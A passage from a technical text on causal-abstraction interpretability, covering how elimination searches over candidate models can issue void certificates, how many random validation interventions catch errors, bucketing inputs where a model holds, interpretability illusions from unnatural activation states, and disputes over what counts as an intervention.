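Suppose the site in the adding network holds only the third digit, $c$, but the experimenter's list still contains only H1 to H4. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), the network outputs 12, as H1 predicts. Only H1 remains, so the search stops and certifies that H1 agrees with the network. This certificate is invalid, because H1 and the true model predict the same output for only 5.5% of random pairs.

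Every certificate from elimination relies on the true model being among the candidates. Eliminating all of them would show that it isn't, but this can never happen with yes/no outputs. On a separating intervention, at least one remaining candidate predicts "yes" and at least one predicts "no", so some candidate survives whatever the network outputs.

### Errors that every candidate shares

A search that runs only separating interventions never tests a prediction that all the candidates share. Khanzadeh and colleagues built "bypass" networks to show the consequences. Ten of these networks, for the task with red and green digits, have two encoders for the pointer. The researchers trained the first to encode the pointer's size as a single bit, and it does so for 99% of pointers whose colour doesn't match their size. But the network's output depends on the second encoder, which learned to follow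 the pointer's colour, and not on this bit.

An auditor who can only edit images can correctly certify that these networks' output follows the pointer's colour. That describes the networks' behaviour but not the pointer's bit, where a probe would find size instead of colour.

If the auditor can also overwrite the bits, none of the 64 candidates fits, because in all of them the pointer's bit decides which digit counts. Take the earlier image with a large red pointer, a small green left digit and a large red right digit. The first four interventions go as they would for any network that relies on colour. To test the left digit, the search then sets the pointer's bit to 0, which would select the left digit under every candidate. But the network keeps using the right digit, so it outputs 1 both times.

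| Intervention | Output | What the search concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer's bit to 0, left digit recoloured red | 1 | The left bit is 1 for small red digits |
| Pointer's bit to 0, left digit swapped for a large green one | 1 | The left bit is 1 for large green digits |

The search therefore ends with the conclusion that the left bit is 1 if the digit is large or red, when it actually depends only on colour. Setting the pointer's bit to 0 and changing nothing else would have exposed the mistake. The left digit is small and green, so every candidate predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1. The search never runs this intervention because the candidates all predict the same output.

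The continuous version of the task had three bypass networks, with ten images each. In these networks, the pointer's unit and the second encoder both follow colour and agree on every observed image. The table shows the results when the auditor could both edit images and overwrite the pointer's unit. "Random probing" means picking interventions at random from all those within the radius, whether or not they separate any candidates.

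| Task | Void certificates | Void certificates that 20 random interventions refuted | Random-probing runs that ruled out every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, $R = 2$ | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Continuous colours, $R = 1$ | 97% | 69% | 97% |

The last row comes from only 30 runs, so 69% means that about 20 of 29 certificates were void. A smaller share were void at smaller radii, 51% at $R = 1$ with two colours and 37% at $R = 0.5$ with continuous ones. With two colours and a radius of 1, the certificate was still correct when the left and right digits had the same size, because selecting the wrong one then made no difference within a single change.

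### How many random interventions to add

Khanzadeh and colleagues propose validation as the remedy. After the search stops, the experimenter draws random interventions that the search hasn't run, all within the radius, and compares the network's outputs with the predictions that the surviving candidates share. If any output contradicts those predictions, the whole candidate set is refuted.

How many to run depends on how rare an error the experimenter wants to catch. Suppose the shared prediction is wrong on a share $\rho$ of the interventions. Each random intervention misses the error with probability $1 - \rho$, so the probability that $n$ of them all miss it is

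$$(1 - \rho)^n \le e^{-\rho n}$$

The chance that $n$ independently sampled interventions all miss an error is at most $\beta$ once $n$ reaches $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of interventions on which the error appears. For example, 30 interventions are enough for a 95% chance of catching an error that appears on 10% of them.

| Share of interventions with the error | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
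|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 24 |
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 5% | 60 | 93 |
| 1% | 300 | 461 |

If $n$ random interventions produce no contradiction, the same formula lets the experimenter be 95% confident that the error share is below about $3/n$. After twenty interventions without a contradiction, the error share could still be as high as about 15%. In the continuous study, twenty interventions caught 69% of the void certificates. If all the void certificates had the same error share, it would be about 6%, and catching 95% of them would have taken about 50 interventions.

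Validation provides no evidence about interventions outside the family. An auditor who can only edit images could run every edit within the radius on a bypass network without discovering that the pointer's bit does nothing.

A single contradiction rules out a candidate only if the right candidate should match the network exactly. Even the boundary models of Alpaca's price check had an IIA well short of 100%, so one failure in twenty would be weak evidence against a candidate there. The experimenter should instead set a tolerable failure rate in advance and then estimate the actual rate. With 100 random interventions and a true rate of 10%, the estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

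The experimenter also has to divide a limited number of experiments between separation and validation. An efficient search needs only about one more yes/no experiment when the number of candidates doubles, but validation needs twice as many random interventions to catch an error share half as large. With 64 candidates, separation can take as few as six experiments, while validation takes 30 for a 10% error share, so most of the experiments go to validation.

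Random interventions could both separate the candidates and validate the remaining predictions, but they would be less efficient. A false candidate with an error share of at least $\rho$ survives $n$ random interventions with probability at most $e^{-\rho n}$. To keep the probability that any of $K$ such candidates survives to at most $\beta$, the experimenter needs $\ln(K/\beta)/\rho$ interventions, which is 72 for 64 candidates. Separating the candidates first and then validating the one remaining set of predictions takes 36 in total.

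The two-colour study supports the same conclusion. When a candidate was right and overwrites were available at $R = 2$, the search followed by twenty random interventions would have changed about 46 variables on average, roughly half as many as random probing alone. On the bypass networks, random probing changed only 19.1 because it stopped at the first result that ruled out every candidate. Validation can also stop at the first such result.

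The experimenter should do some validation before the search. This can be done by listing the assumptions all the candidates share, such as that the network uses the site at all, and running one or two interventions on which they all predict a changed output. On a bypass network, overwriting only the pointer's bit is such a test whenever the left and right digits differ in size. These chosen tests don't replace the random ones, because the formula applies only to random draws and the experimenter may miss an assumption.

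### Candidates that hold on some inputs

After validation refutes a candidate, the failures may show what is missing from it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give a recipe for finding the inputs on which a high-level model holds:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for one high-level variable. The later steps are useful if its IIA is above chance but well short of perfect.
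3. Connect two inputs if swapping the aligned activations between them gives the predicted output in both directions. Then look for a large group of inputs, called a bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either labelled features of the input or features of the network's activations.

Finding the largest such group exactly is too slow in general, so they grow groups greedily from the ten inputs with the most connections.

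The first test of this method used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$ with 99.7% accuracy. Each $o$ is an equality or inequality test on two particular tokens in the prompt. The starting causal model was deliberately crude, with the final answer as its only variable. Its IIA was 78% at one site in layer 7.

The main bucket at that site contained mostly inputs for which $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, and the remaining inputs were mostly those for which it is true. When $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, the answer is simply $o_3$, so a site that carries only $o_3$ looks as if it carries the answer. We can check whether this explains the score. If the site carries $o_3$, the crude model fails when the source has $o_3$ false and $o_1 \land o_2$ is true for just one of the two inputs. Each $o$ is true half the time, so with independent values the probability is

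$$\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 18.75\%$$

The expected IIA is therefore about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

This suggested adding $o_1 \land o_2$ as a variable of its own. An alignment search found it almost perfectly at one site and only partly at an earlier one. Repeating the recipe at the earlier site gave a bucket in which $o_1$ was always false, and this split the new variable into $o_1$ and $o_2$. The two passes recovered the whole model from the answer alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$. Searching equally hard for that formula's intermediate variables and comparing the scores would test this more directly.

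They also applied the recipe to the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had studied, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and lists of ten groups. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The recipe put questions about the first three groups and the last one in the main bucket, and questions about the remaining six in the other. This matches the earlier finding that the mechanism works best near the ends of a list. On new inputs, a classifier given only the group's position selected a set with 90% IIA. One that used features of the network's activations reached 98%, so position alone doesn't fully determine where the causal model holds.

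High IIA within a bucket supports a candidate only if the variable takes different values within that bucket, however. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that encodes the language spoken in a city. The alignment had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but the recipe still found buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Swapping "English" for "English" shouldn't change anything, so a site with no effect would also score well in such a bucket. Li and colleagues treat the result as a failure of the alignment, which distinguishes a few languages but doesn't represent language in general.

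A model that holds only within buckets also predicts less. If two buckets each contain half the inputs, half of all random pairs cross from one to the other, and the model makes no reliable prediction for those. With ten equal buckets, 90% of pairs cross. With one input per bucket, every model fits perfectly but predicts nothing about pairs of different inputs. Reports should therefore give the share of pairs that fall within a single bucket, along with the IIA on those pairs.

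Pîslar and colleagues studied this trade-off when they combined simple models of addition in GPT-2 small, most of which were only partly accurate in the middle layers. Their method assigns different inputs to different models, in effect treating the network as if it had different computational states, and can leave some inputs unexplained. The combination explains fewer inputs as the required IIA rises, and the researcher chooses how high to set it.

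When several mechanisms act on the same input, a weighted sum like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues built works better than assigning each input to one model. The pattern of failures can help researchers choose between the two approaches. A sharp boundary between inputs where a model works and inputs where it fails suggests separate states, while frequent near misses on all kinds of input suggest a mixture.

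Either way, the improved model joins the candidate set and requires new interventions. The recipe also requires a task and an initial hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up until no large bucket remains.

### States the network never reaches by itself

Even when the right model is on the list, an intervention can give a misleading result by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Suppose a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, has a site with two neurons. The first, $u$, holds $a$, but nothing downstream uses it. The second, $v$, is 0 for every input, and the network adds $2v$ to its output. The digits reach the output by another route, so the network outputs $a + b + c + 2v$, which is the correct sum for every input.

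We now align H3's variable, $a$, with the direction in which $u$ and $v$ increase together. For the base (1, 2, 3) and a source that starts with 4, the intervention moves $(u, v)$ along that direction from (1, 0) to (2.5, 1.5), so that $u + v = 4$. The output becomes 6 + 3 = 9, as H3 predicts. The output matches H3's prediction for every other pair of inputs too, so H3 has an IIA of 100% at a site that the network doesn't use. However, no input gives $v = 1.5$, and replacing the values of both neurons with those from the source would leave $v$ at 0 and the output at 6.

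This example adapts a three-neuron network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), who call the effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* They argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their alignments. The dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic of the toy network, but it leaves open how often trained networks behave this way.

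In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions often move activations away from those that occur naturally. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs, as $v$ is in the example. To reduce the risk, when fitting an alignment they add a penalty that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

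Rejecting every unnatural state would be too strict. Interchange interventions are useful because they combine values from different inputs, and some candidates differ only in combinations that never occur naturally. For example, the XOR labellings "not $u$" and "$v$ and not $u$" disagree only when both values are 0. That disagreement may not matter to someone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs, but it does matter to someone who plans to edit the network's activations.

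A candidate sometimes implies which ordinary input should produce the altered state. Under H1, copying $a + b = 9$ into the base (1, 2, 3) should have the same effect as running (4, 5, 3). The experimenter can run that input too and compare the later activations as well as the outputs. Large differences would suggest that the intervention changed something besides $a + b$.

Elimination is particularly vulnerable to unnatural states because it can discard the true model after one misleading result. Requiring a candidate to fail with several different sources before removing it is safer, but takes more runs.

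### Disputes over what counts as the intervention

If we allow for bad answers, a supporter of H1 can dismiss a result that contradicts it by saying that the swap didn't really set $a + b$. If that reply is always available, no experiment can refute H1. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this problem affects causal models in general.

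A dialogue illustrates the problem. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia says that A causes B, so setting B to 5 should leave A as it was. Omar finds a way to fix B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other ways until A stays as it was, and she declares her prediction confirmed. But she accepted only an action that produced the result she predicted, so the test could not have disproved her claim.

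Under the rule behind her replies, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable in the intended way, doesn't change how any other variable depends on its causes, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts. Under this rule, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every interventional test.

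They also prove that the problem is hard to avoid. Consider four plausible requirements for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- An action that has the same effects as a modelled intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
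- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Only the circular rule meets all four conditions, so a test that can fail has to give up at least one of them. For example, one can refuse to explain an unexpected result as a simultaneous intervention on several variables.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of LDL cholesterol raises a measure of heart disease by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, heart disease rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model with only total cholesterol and heart disease would therefore predict that raising the total by one unit increases heart disease by 0.5, but raising it through LDL alone increases heart disease by 2. Under the circular rule, the modeller can say that the action also intervened on heart disease, whereas under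 a stricter rule the result refutes the model, even if nobody knows that there are two kinds of cholesterol.

The same test works on a neural network, where many sources can give a high-level variable the same value. With the base (1, 2, 3), the sources (4, 5, 9), (0, 9, 9) and (9, 0, 1) all set $a + b$ to 9, so H1 predicts an output of 12 each time. If the site holds only $a$, the outputs are 9, 5 and 14. A supporter of H1 who agreed before the runs that all three sources were valid ways to set $a + b$ can't reject two of them afterwards.

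Another of their proposals counts only the simplest action that achieves the intended change. Whether a model passes can then depend on how "simplest" is defined. In one example, a figure can go to any of three places on the left, two of which give a reward of +1 and one a reward of −1. A model that represents only left and right predicts +1 two thirds of the time. This is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, with equal probability, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest one, which gives −1. A similar choice arises with interchange interventions, where a candidate can pass when results are averaged over random sources but fail when its prediction must hold for each source.

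Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over Omar and Sofia because they can see exactly which activations an intervention overwrote, and the weights that determine everything downstream stay the same. The dispute is therefore about whether the alignment identifies the right activations. If the experimenter fixes the alignment before the test, a failure counts against the candidate, which includes the alignment. The same high-level model with a new alignment is a new candidate and has to pass new tests.

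The experimenter can still exclude an intervention for a reason that doesn't depend on the output, such as activations far outside the natural range. They should set the limit before seeing any results and apply it to every candidate whose prediction the intervention tests.
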